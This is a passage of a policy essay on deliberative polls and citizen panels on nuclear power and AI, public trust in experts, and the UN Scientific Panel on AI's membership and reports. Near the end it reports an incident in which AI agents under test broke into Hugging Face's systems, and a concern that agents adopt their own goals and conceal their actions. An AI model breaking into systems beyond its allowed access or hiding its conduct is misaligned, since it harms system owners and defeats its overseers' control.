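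Japan's deliberative poll took place in August 2012, seventeen months after the Fukushima nuclear accident. *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014) quotes Fishkin as saying it was the first such poll that a national government had commissioned before making a major decision. The organisers surveyed 6,849 people by telephone, and 285 of those who expressed interest came to Tokyo for two days (*Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions*). They considered three options for nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030: zero, 15 percent, or 20 to 25 percent.

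Support for zero nuclear power in Japan rose from 32.6 percent in the telephone survey to 46.7 percent after the discussions. Support for a 15 percent nuclear share fell from 16.8 to 15.4 percent, and support for the highest share stayed at 13 percent. The rest chose more than one option, according to Eco-Business' *Japan citizens favor zero nuclear in debate over energy options*.

Critics of deliberative polls object that experts and officials write the briefings and can use them to steer participants. The Japanese poll gives some support to this objection. Support for zero nuclear power had already reached 41.1 percent when participants arrived in Tokyo, so more than half of the increase came after they received the briefing materials but before they discussed anything. The news may also have had an effect, since there were large protests against nuclear power that summer. Official bodies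 had also chosen the three options (Japan for Sustainability, 2012).

But if officials were trying to steer the result, they failed. *Support for nuke-free Japan defies government calculations* reports that the government had expected more support for the 15 percent option, which matched its plan to retire reactors after 40 years.

South Korea used a different safeguard in 2017, when its government asked a citizens' panel whether to finish two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel. Supporters and opponents each wrote their own part of the briefing book. The organisers surveyed 20,006 people and chose 500 of those willing to take part, matching them to the population by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. About a month later, 471 of them completed the process with a three-day meeting.

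| Poll | Participants | Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, 1998 | more than 200 | Use more renewable energy | 51% | 76% |
| Japan, 2012 | 285 | No nuclear power by 2030 | 32.6% | 46.7% |
| South Korea, 2017 | 471 | Finish the two reactors | 36.6% | 59.5% |

The large apparent shift towards nuclear power in the Korean poll came mostly from undecided people, who divided in roughly the same way as everyone else. In the first survey 35.8 percent were undecided, but everyone had to choose in the final question. Among those with an opinion at the start, 57 percent already wanted to finish the reactors. A 53 percent majority of participants also favoured reducing the country's reliance on nuclear power in future. The government followed both conclusions.

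Korea also has a rough benchmark for expert opinion. That summer, more than 400 professors, many of them in nuclear engineering, signed a statement against phasing out nuclear power. The participants came to agree with the professors about the two reactors but not about nuclear power's long-term future. The signatories weren't a representative sample of energy experts, though, and the nuclear engineers among them had careers at stake.

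Japanese participants moved against nuclear power, while Korean participants, on balance, accepted two new reactors. This counts against the idea that learning about nuclear power pushes people in the same direction everywhere. It isn't evidence that the two publics grew apart, because the questions were too different.

Another objection is that the effects fade. White (2015), in *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy*, concludes that the debate influenced policy only until the government changed a few months later. Participants' opinions may last longer. About a year after a 2019 deliberative poll of more than 500 American voters, Fishkin and colleagues found that participants still differed from the control group in how they planned to vote. But that poll was about national politics, so it doesn't show that people keep the views they form over a weekend about a technology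 they rarely think about.

### Forums on AI chatbots, agents and glasses

The Meta and Stanford forums come closest to testing deliberation about one technology in several countries. The 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,108. The 2024 forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, had nearly 900 participants in five countries and 1,033 controls, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). The 2025 forum on AI glasses had 319 participants in the United States and 261 in India.

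All three forums asked participants whether AI had a positive impact on their everyday life, work and personal life. The table gives the share who thought so, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's American report and its report on India (2026).

| Year | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
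| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | India | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

Participants became more positive every time. AI experts in the United States and Germany are more positive than their publics, so this is the best evidence that informed publics move towards experts, though they don't seem to move very far. In Pew's 2024 survey, 76 percent of American AI experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally. Measured against that figure, the American participants in 2025 moved about a quarter of the way towards the experts, but this is only a rough indication because the two questions differ.

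American opinion also changed more between forums than during them. Participants in 2025 were less positive after deliberating than those in 2023 had been before they started.

The forums' proposals about what AI should be allowed to do are closer to pure value questions, and participants became stricter on many of them. Support for AI glasses that always process their surroundings and automatically select what to record fell from 52.5 to 39.4 percent in India, and from 18.2 to 16.0 percent in the United States. American support for having no rules on using AI glasses in public fell from 35.8 to 24.3 percent. In 2023, participants in all four countries turned against chatbots that use past conversations without telling people.

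So people can become more hopeful about AI and less willing to let it be used without limits. It is unclear whether the second change moved them towards experts or away from them. German AI experts disliked AI surveillance in public places even more than the public did, so they might well have agreed with the participants about the glasses.

Most opinions changed little. Chang and colleagues compared how opinions changed among participants and the control group on 36 proposals in each of the four countries. The changes differed significantly in 30 of the 144 comparisons. About seven would differ significantly by chance, so deliberation had a real effect, but on a minority of questions.

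Deliberation can also push similar forecasts in opposite directions. In 2023, agreement that chatbots will make people feel less lonely rose in Germany, Spain and the United States. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by the lab's parent centre, Stanford CDDRL, reports that agreement with a similar statement fell in 2024. The 2024 forum involved different countries, including Nigeria, and different briefings. Participants in both forums were better informed than before, but the two groups can't both have moved towards the truth unless chatbots affect loneliness differently in the two sets of countries.

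### Whether countries grew more alike

If national differences in opinion came mainly from ignorance, informing everyone should shrink them. The forums show very little narrowing. In 2023 the most and least positive countries were 27.8 points apart on AI's impact before deliberation and 27.3 points apart afterwards. In 2024 the gap grew from 14.5 to 24.9 points, because opinion barely moved in South Africa. In 2025 the gap between India and the United States shrank from 39.5 to 35.1 points.

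The results for specific proposals are similar. Across 26 of the proposals about chatbots, the average gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring countries fell from 1.05 to 0.97 points on the ten-point scale. Across 22 of the questions about AI glasses, the average gap between Americans and Indians fell from 1.77 to 1.65. These reductions of 7 or 8 percent are small enough to be noise.

Indians and Americans converged on some questions. About 80 percent of each ended up in favor of letting workplaces and schools decide how people may use AI glasses there. But the two publics stayed more than 30 points apart on whether governments should decide how people use the glasses in public. Support for that rose from 31.6 to 38.9 percent in the United States and from 64.9 to 74.1 percent in India. A panel writing one rule for both countries couldn't expect better information to settle that disagreement.

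This is a point in favour of national seats, because the differences between national publics seem to persist after deliberation and somebody has to convey them to the panel.

### Who takes part and who asks the questions

People who accept an invitation to discuss AI for a weekend differ from those who decline. For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its online panels. A third expressed interest, and 1,545 (about 9 percent) took part. Around 60 percent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event. Pew found a few months later that only 23 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT.

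Comparing participants with the control group can show that the event changed opinions, but not that volunteers think like everyone else, because YouGov drew the control group from the same third of people who had expressed interest. This weakens the usual reply that participants resemble the control group, even though the two groups' opinions were close beforehand in Brazil, Spain and the United States.

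In Germany, even the control group differed from the participants on 13 of the 36 proposals. This may explain one apparent case of convergence. Before the event, 26 percent of German participants thought that informed users should be able to use chatbots however they like, including for romance, compared with 30 to 38 percent in the other countries. Afterwards, the figure was 37 or 38 percent in all four countries. The German control group was much less opposed from the start, so the German participants may have begun with unusually strict answers and moved back towards the average.

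The lab calls the Indian sample for the AI glasses forum representative, but 63 percent of participants lived in cities and 45 percent were graduates, while most Indians live in the countryside and few have degrees. If education accounts for part of the gap between experts and publics, this group started out closer to experts than most Indians are.

South Korea's organisers partly dealt with self-selection by choosing participants whose mix of opinions on the reactors matched the country's. Organisers of AI forums could likewise match participants to the public on how much they use AI.

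Sponsors also choose the questions. Meta's 2024 forum asked how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", not whether people wanted them. Meta also picked the countries for the 2023 forum. In *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta concluded that the public broadly supported its vision of personalised AI. Stanford's summary of the same forum put more weight on transparency, consent and privacy. Both readings fit the results, since participants liked personalisation when they could control it.

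The organisers have some good replies to this objection. Stanford publishes the results, including those unfavourable to a company selling AI glasses, and outside groups check the briefings. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, was one of those groups for a November 2025 forum on AI agents, which had 503 participants in the United States and India. Six companies took part, including Microsoft and PayPal, so no single firm controlled the agenda (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*). Participants were wary of agents that handle medical or financial tasks, but less so if the agent needed a person's final approval. The lab planned another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies.

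Still, six AI companies may share an interest in not asking certain questions. The lab described the forum's topics beforehand as ones "the AI industry is considering" (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*). It would be better to take the agenda from another source, as the lab did in October 2025, when 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*).

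Participants mostly thought the process was fair, but one in five Americans in the AI glasses forum agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

### Citizens on values, experts on evidence

An institution can ask experts and the public the questions that suit each group, rather than wait to see whether the public comes to agree with the experts. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service, tried this from 2002. Its expert committees judged the evidence on each treatment, and a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public advised on the social values the committees should apply.

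In the solvent example, the experts would supply the probability of cancer, and the citizens would weigh illness against needless regulation.

NICE chose council members to reflect the population in age, sex, ethnicity and background, and excluded people who worked for the health service or the drug industry. Members met for two or three days at a time, questioned experts and wrote a report. They had applied to join, so the council wasn't a random sample, and its reports don't give the before-and-after figures that a deliberative poll produces.

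The council's conclusions were sometimes close to those of professional ethicists. For example, most members thought NICE shouldn't value a year of life more for the young than for the old, although age could matter if it affected how well a treatment worked. NICE adopted this principle, and most American bioethicists hold a similar view.

The council and NICE disagreed about the *rule of rescue*, the impulse to save an identifiable person in immediate danger, whatever the cost. In 2006, 21 of the 27 council members present said NICE should allow for it in some form. NICE declined in its 2008 guidance on social value judgements, arguing that money spent on rescuing one patient is then unavailable to other patients, who are anonymous and have nobody to speak for them.

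The council had heard that argument, and few of the facts were in dispute, so this is about as clear a case as there is of a value gap that remains after deliberation. It also shows a limit of dividing the work so that citizens advise on values. Unless the institution has to follow their advice, it uses its own values to decide which parts to accept. NICE stopped convening the council in the mid-2010s and later replaced it with a programme that recruits a new group for each topic.

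### A global assembly on genome editing

In a 2020 paper in *Science*, the political theorist John Dryzek of the University of Canberra and colleagues proposed a citizens' assembly on genome editing with at least 100 members from around the world. Members from different countries would deliberate together, unlike the participants in Meta's forums, who met only people from their own country. People who had worked on genome editing or campaigned about it would not be included.

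A hundred randomly chosen people would represent world opinion fairly well. If individuals vary as much as in the earlier example, the group's average would typically be off by about 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for the invented panel of forty experts. Real members would be volunteers, though, and their views as a group could also differ from world opinion.

National events came first, and the global assembly doesn't seem to have published any conclusions. In Britain, 21 people with personal or family experience of genetic conditions met in 2022 to discuss whether the government should consider changing the law to allow editing human embryos for serious genetic conditions. Seventeen said yes and four said no. The share in favour was higher than the 70 percent median in Pew's survey for treating a serious disease in a baby, but the organisers had chosen people with a stake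 in the answer. They know more than most people about living with these conditions and may also want a treatment more.

The British jury was more open to embryo editing than the WHO committee was in 2019, but the two answered different questions. The committee and Pew's respondents had also answered different questions. The organisers of a global assembly could avoid this problem by also giving its final questionnaire to the scientists and ethicists who answer its members' questions.

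## Whether people accept experts who differ from them

People can accept decisions by experts whose values they don't share. If they do so knowingly, the difference does less damage to the panel's standing, although the panel still doesn't represent them. If they accept the panel only because they assume its members share their values, they may object when they learn that the members don't.

Suppose a Kenyan farmer says that scientists should decide whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. She may think that scientists want what she wants, or that the question is purely technical. But she has agreed to let people with different values decide for her only if she knows that the scientists might care less about her harvest than she does, and still prefers them to alternatives such as her government.

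The available studies asked people about scientists in general or about invented panels and councils, not about a sitting international panel.

### Who should decide about climate engineering

In *Between inflated expectations and inherent distrust*, Fritz, Losi and colleagues (2025) studied what people in 22 countries want from experts on technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air or reflect sunlight. Between August 2022 and January 2023 they surveyed 22,222 people and held an urban and a rural focus group in each country, with 323 participants in all.

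The focus groups mostly used "experts" to mean natural scientists and engineers, such as geologists, chemists and atmospheric physicists. They hardly mentioned social scientists, apart from a few references to economists. Some participants also wanted to hear from farmers about storing carbon in soil, or from fishermen about brightening clouds over the sea. Nobody suggested people with that kind of practical knowledge for stratospheric particles or mirrors in space.

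Participants in every country wanted experts to study the options and advise politicians, and this was by far the most common role they described. In more than half of the countries, some participants wanted experts to make the decisions themselves. Fritz and colleagues give no percentages for either view, and about 15 participants per country would be too few to estimate them. If participants didn't mention scientists, the moderators asked what they expected from scientists "when it comes to taking decisions", which may have encouraged some participants to give scientists a larger role.

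Distrust of politicians seems to be one reason people want experts to decide. A British participant argued that the decision shouldn't be up to world leaders because some of them don't believe in climate change. In the survey, people rated how much they trusted various institutions to use the technologies responsibly. Universities and research institutions came first in every country except China, where people trusted their government and international bodies more. National governments usually came last. They were rated far below universities and research institutions in Austria, Germany and Poland, but the gap was much smaller in Saudi Arabia, India and Indonesia.

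Fritz and colleagues treat the link between distrust of government and support for expert rule as tentative. Their evidence on who should decide comes from the focus groups and their trust figures from the survey, so they couldn't check whether the people who distrust their government are the ones who would let scientists decide. If the link is real, some people may choose experts as the lesser evil, without believing that experts share their values.

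Other participants seem to have delegated because they expected too much of science. One Polish participant wanted "100% certainty that this will not destroy our planet". Scientists can't provide that, since models and small trials can't reveal every effect of a global scheme. If scientists could be certain whether something was safe, the panellists in the solvent example would all reach the same verdict, whatever their values. People who expect certainty therefore have little reason to ask how experts would weigh any remaining risk.

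### People who don't want the public to decide

When the same focus groups discussed the public's role, participants most often wanted information, then practical ways to help, such as planting trees, and then consultation. In most of the countries, particularly the richer ones, participants also talked about the public deciding directly, for example by referendum. This came up most often for stratospheric particles, but the view that the public shouldn't or wouldn't have a say was also most common for technologies that reflect sunlight.

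Participants who doubted that the public should decide mostly said the subject was too complex. This argument was especially common in Germany, and some Europeans cited the Brexit referendum as a warning. Others thought public votes would take too long, or that the whole world would never agree. In one German group, a participant didn't want people who deny climate change to vote on it. Another replied that a democracy can't exclude people for being badly informed. A Norwegian wanted decisions to follow the science, but with an organisation like the United Nations in charge of the scientists.

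Some participants expected to have no say even though they had not chosen to leave decisions to others. Several Australians and Americans said the authorities would ignore them. Chinese participants generally expected the government to decide and the public to carry out its policies. In a poll with only one question, whether the public should decide, a resigned Australian, a Chinese participant who trusts the government and a Spaniard who would rather leave it to scientists might all answer "no".

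### Experiments on who sits on a panel

The best-known experiment on whether a panel's membership changes how people judge it comes from Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo's *All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy* (2018). The researchers gave a representative sample of Americans an invented newspaper article about an eight-member committee of a state legislature. Depending on the version, the committee had eight men or four men and four women, and it raised or lowered the penalties for sexual harassment.

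People judged the decision-making process to be fairer when women were on the committee, whether it raised or lowered the penalties. They also thought better of a decision to lower the penalties when women had taken part, but the committee's make-up made no difference to their view of a decision to raise them. In a separate version about penalties for mistreating farm animals, including women again improved people's view of the process but not of the decision.

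*Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2025) reports a later experiment that asked people in 12 democracies in the Americas, Europe and Australasia about local councils. Every council decided to require training on preventing either sexual harassment or the mistreatment of animals. Some participants also read that a rule had required parties to nominate equal numbers of men and women. The table shows how much higher people rated the mixed-gender councils than the all-male one, in standard deviations.

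| Subject of the training | How the council became balanced | Decision | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment | Not mentioned | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Sexual harassment | Equal numbers required | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Mistreatment of animals | Not mentioned | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Mistreatment of animals | Equal numbers required | 0.12 | 0.65 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.30 raises a typical person's rating above about 62 percent of the ratings for the all-male council, and an effect of 0.85 above about 80 percent.

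The effects on how people judged the process are probably overestimated, because one question told people to think about "the gender composition of the council" before judging its fairness. The effects on how they judged the decision are modest but don't have this problem, and they show that people judge an identical decision partly by who made it.

The results for the equal-numbers rule are relevant to national seats, which also exist because of a rule or custom. In most countries, balanced councils lost only a small part of their advantage when people knew about the rule. In the United States and Britain, however, people thought no better of the decision on harassment when the council was balanced because of the rule than when it was all male. Some people there might likewise discount a panellist if they believed she was chosen for her nationality.

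These were elected councils, and people may expect more resemblance from them than from experts. In *Beyond Neutrality*, Zenklusen, Krishnan and Bertsou tested invented expert panels in two British experiments with about 5,500 people in total. They varied the panellists' home towns, as a sign of social background, and their academic disciplines. More variety in either increased trust, though less among right-leaning people. None of these experiments varied the members' nationality, although a panel with members from different British towns resembles an international panel on a small scale.

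People may care about such traits because they treat them as clues to an expert's intentions. *Representation in science and trust in scientists in the USA* reports that members of groups with less trust in science, such as women and people of lower economic status, put more trust in scientists like themselves. They saw those scientists as more benevolent and, in most cases, more honest. Among people from groups with high trust, trust mostly didn't depend on who the scientists were.

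This could mislead people about a panel's technology values, since even people with similar broader values disagreed about AI in the 24-country survey. A Senegalese viewer who sees a Senegalese name on the UN panel may trust the panel more without learning much about whether that member shares her view of AI tutors.

### Experts compared with randomly chosen users

People sometimes prefer experts to people like themselves. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions to remove disputed posts or leave them up. They randomly attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Deciding what may stay on Facebook is fairly similar to deciding what a chatbot may say.

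Participants answered five questions about each decision, on matters such as trust and fairness, giving it a total score between 5 and 25. The experts scored 1.7 points higher than the jury and 1.8 higher than the algorithm, although Pan and colleagues had expected the jury to outscore the experts. Forty-one percent of participants trusted the experts most, 30 percent the algorithm and 28 percent the jury, even though 51 percent thought the algorithm was the most impartial.

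Whether people agreed with a decision mattered more than who made it. Each step up the agreement scale added about 1.9 points, slightly more than the difference between experts and a jury. An expert panel that often made decisions its public disliked could therefore soon lose its advantage.

The study was small, and its participants were more educated than Americans in general. They read only short descriptions of the four processes, which didn't reveal the experts' views on free speech. Some participants may have chosen the experts because they assumed sensible people would share their own views.

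### Trust in scientists with other priorities

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating trust from agreement. The survey covered 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Trust in scientists averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5 and wasn't low in any country. People were surer of scientists' ability than of their goodwill. Seventy-eight percent thought scientists were qualified to do important research, 56 percent thought most were concerned about people's well-being, and 42 percent thought they paid attention to others' views. Only 21 percent disagreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy.

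Cologna and colleagues found no clear relationship across countries between trust in scientists and trust in government. Distrust of politicians therefore doesn't seem to make people trust scientists. People who distrust politicians could still want scientists to decide, because that choice depends on which group they trust more.

The survey also asked people how much priority scientists should give to four goals, and how strongly they thought science pursued them. Respondents gave the highest priority to public health (4.49 out of 5), then energy problems (4.38), poverty (4.09) and military technology (3.10). On average, they thought science paid too little attention to the first three, especially poverty, and too much to military technology. Countries differed most visibly on military research, where the desired priority ranged from 1.88 in Uruguay to 4.07 in the Democratic Republic of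 Congo.

This is a gap between what people want and what they believe science does. The survey didn't ask scientists, many of whom might also put poverty first but work on whatever governments and companies will fund. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two questions used different scales. According to *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, which describes the survey's data, one ran from "very low priority" to "very high priority" and the other from "not at all" to "very strongly". But if the labels alone had caused the gaps, all four would probably run in the same direction, and the one for military technology doesn't.

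The average person has moderate trust in scientists but believes that science has partly the wrong priorities, which is good evidence that people can trust scientists without fully agreeing with them. But people who saw a larger shortfall in work on health, energy or poverty tended to trust scientists less, as did those who thought science too focused on military technology. Disagreement about priorities may reduce trust, or people who already trust scientists may assume that they are working on the right things.

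### Learning that experts have different values

In none of these studies were people told how a panel's values differed from their own and then asked whether they still accepted it, but there are reasons to expect some loss of trust. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024) surveyed 2,780 Americans for *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*. They found that judgments of scientists' morality and competence best predicted trust in them, and that trust in turn predicted willingness to give them influence over social problems. People who discover that an expert has different moral priorities may think her less moral and so trust her less.

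The nearest test concerns party politics. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports an experiment in which some Americans learned that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 US presidential election. Supporters of Donald Trump who learned of the endorsement had less trust in *Nature* and, to a much smaller extent, in American scientists generally. They thought scientists were more biased and less well informed, although an endorsement is little evidence of what anyone knows. Biden supporters' trust in scientists didn't rise detectably, so experts who are open about their values may lose some people's trust without gaining anyone else's.

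A presidential election divides Americans far more than most questions about technology do, and *Nature* chose to take a side publicly. An ethics panel, by contrast, has to make value judgements, so people may be more forgiving when they learn what its members think. They might even trust the panel more for being open about this.

Researchers could test this directly by describing the same panel and the same decision to everyone, then telling a random half that most of the panel's members disagree with most of the public on a relevant value question. For a panel on AI, the question could be whether developers should ever build AI with subjective experience, on which AI researchers and American adults differed. The decision would need to stay the same because Pan and colleagues found that people judge a panel largely by whether they agree with its decisions. About 400 people in each half would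 be enough to detect a fall in acceptance of 0.2 standard deviations, which is smaller than the effect of an all-male council on people's view of the harassment decision.

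## International AI panels and decisions about access

At least three expert bodies that recruit partly by country now advise governments or regulators on AI. They are the UN's scientific panel, the advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and a panel that the European Union created under its AI Act. Their work increasingly bears on *access decisions*, which determine who may use an AI model, which of its abilities they may use, and under what conditions. Developers and a few governments make these decisions, and of these three bodies, only the EU panel has a formal way to influence the outcome.

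The public records cover actual panel members. Like the records on IPCC authors, they show where members come from and where they work, but not what they value.

### How the UN chose its panel

The UN took applications for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people, about one applicant in 65, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years.

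The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's founding resolution, sets the selection rules. Guterres was to look for outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines, and geographic and gender balance, with "due consideration to nominations from Member States". No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and members serve in a personal capacity. The rules do not address public opinion about AI in candidates' home countries.

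The drafting of the UN resolution on a Scientific Panel on AI involved a dispute over how much say governments should have in choosing its members. The first draft invited nominations from governments, other interested groups and a network of AI experts. The ICC (2025), a business organisation, asked for a clearer commitment to open nominations. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the May 2025 version gave the choice to a committee of twenty, with governments electing half and the Secretary-General naming the rest. The UN General Assembly's June draft of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) dropped the committee and asked the Secretary-General to consider nominations from governments "and other nominations". The final text settled the dispute with the phrase "due consideration", which it uses only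 for nominations from governments, although anyone could apply.

In a June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke wrote that developing countries wanted more involvement in nominating experts and a channel for giving the panel administrative guidance. Rich countries, he wrote, opposed any route for government influence. Oweke was not a neutral observer, because he had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

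Government nominations help secure consent but can also bring in a ministry's priorities. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, tried to address both concerns by recommending that a council of 40 governments approve experts with no direct ties to government or industry.

The United States requested a recorded vote on Guterres's list. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer also quoted an American complaint about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members.

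Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated because of his links to a state-owned bank. Andrei Neznamov, the member listed under Russia, is a managing director at Sberbank. China wanted the panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue, and Iran wanted those countries to be heard. In UNRIC's account, the delegates argued about mandates, independence and geography, and nobody asked whether the members' views on AI resembled those of their publics.

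### Where the members work

The table sorts the members by UN regional group and compares each member's listed country with the places of work in their UN biography. It counts Türkiye in the Western group, as the UN does in elections.

| Regional group | Members | Main post at a company | Works only in listed country | Ties to both | Works only elsewhere | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
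| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 7 | 21 | 4 | 10 | 5 |

The Western group has 15 of the 40 seats but about an eighth of the world's people, while the Asia-Pacific group has a quarter of the seats and more than half of the people. African members are the most likely to work abroad. Only two of the eight, one in South Africa and one in Uganda, clearly hold all their posts in the country they are listed under.

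The limit of two members per nationality is based on members' citizenship, not on where they work. Two members are listed under the United States, but seven work only there. The limit on affiliations may have had more effect, since Princeton and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, each have the maximum of two members.

At least 29 of the 40 members work mainly at universities or public research institutes. Oweke counted four whose main jobs are at large US technology firms, and the biographies list posts at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Those four are listed under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so their countries alone don't show that they work in the same industry.

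Four people can't move the average of a forty-member panel very far. Even if they differed from the other members by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a very large gap, the panel's average would shift by only 0.04. They could have more influence on a chapter that only a few members wrote, or on a subject where the others defer to them. In Pew's American survey, experts at companies trusted AI companies much more than the public did, so a chapter on corporate self-regulation would be the most important one to check for such influence.

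According to its FAQ, the panel "does not represent any single country or group of countries", but other organisations soon described it differently. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* listed the countries "represented", and ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, introduced the Polish member with the words "Representing Poland". Salkin's informal representatives acquire their role through descriptions like these, despite the official disclaimer.

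### Interests and donors

The founding resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, which the June draft had only encouraged. It doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (July 2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's first report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report listed its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund), but not the amounts or conditions of their donations.

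Tucker and colleagues stressed that this wasn't evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They wanted the panel to publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts. Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism didn't come from an opponent of the idea.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology the panel assesses. It also reported that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

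Such ties don't show what any member values. But if members from many countries depended on the same few funders, any influence the funders had would add to the shared gap.

### Value judgements in the panel's reports

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In its preliminary report (2026), the panel sometimes made value judgements anyway, and sometimes avoided a value question that the subject raised.

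On children's access, the panel wrote that banning minors from all generative AI "would conflict with beneficial educational and healthcare AI applications" and would not protect adults. It called instead for laws that give companies incentives to build safer systems. A total ban would deprive children of some benefits, but whether the protection would justify that loss is a value judgment. The same report describes harms that could support a ban, including sexual deepfakes of children and the death of a 14-year-old boy whose chatbot had encouraged him to "come home" to it. A parent could accept all of the panel's evidence and still want a ban. A ban's failure to protect adults is also not a reason to leave children unprotected. The passage doesn't refer to any survey of parents.

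The panel avoided a value judgement about access. It wrote that national security "will likely restrict access to the most powerful models" and that more computing power and better language coverage would make lagging countries less dependent. It did not say whether security ought to restrict access or whose security should count. The panel had good reason to stop there, since it is not allowed to prescribe policy, but it could still have set out the options, including which countries would wait under each kind of restriction and what they would lose by waiting.

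The report also doesn't show who disagreed about what. According to its disclaimer, it reflects a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement. If the Pakistani and Finnish members had argued about age limits, for example, readers in Pakistan and Finland couldn't tell from the report.

Choosing what to study involves values too. The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in September 2026, was about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), treated neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt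 their own goals and conceal what they do.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) replied in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the agents had done what their set-up encouraged, and that the panel had treated a company's failure as a technical puzzle. They wanted more attention to legal liability. Salvaggio (2026) had made a similar complaint about the July report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The brief did discuss liability and mention corporate choices about training and deployment, so the dispute is mostly about emphasis. It is also partly factual, since the two sides disagree about why the agents behaved as they did. But even if they agreed on the cause, they could still disagree about whether the company should pay.

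Surveys of AI experts are also an uncertain guide to the panel's views, as its concern about losing control of AI shows. Pew found that American AI experts were less likely than the public to expect major harm from AI, but Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, is well known for warning about such harm. On this subject, the views in the panel's reports may be closer to those of the American public than to those of the profession most of its members come from.

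### The advisers to the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Researchers write the report, and a separate advisory panel comments on the drafts. Governments nominate the advisers, so this panel has the closest formal link to governments of any body described here. Bengio described the panel in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* as "representative experts from 30 nations", together with representatives of the EU and the UN.

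A government's nominee can bring local knowledge and help secure her government's consent, but she is representative only in that her government chose her. The panel has no power over any AI model, and the writers, not the advisers, decide what the report contains.

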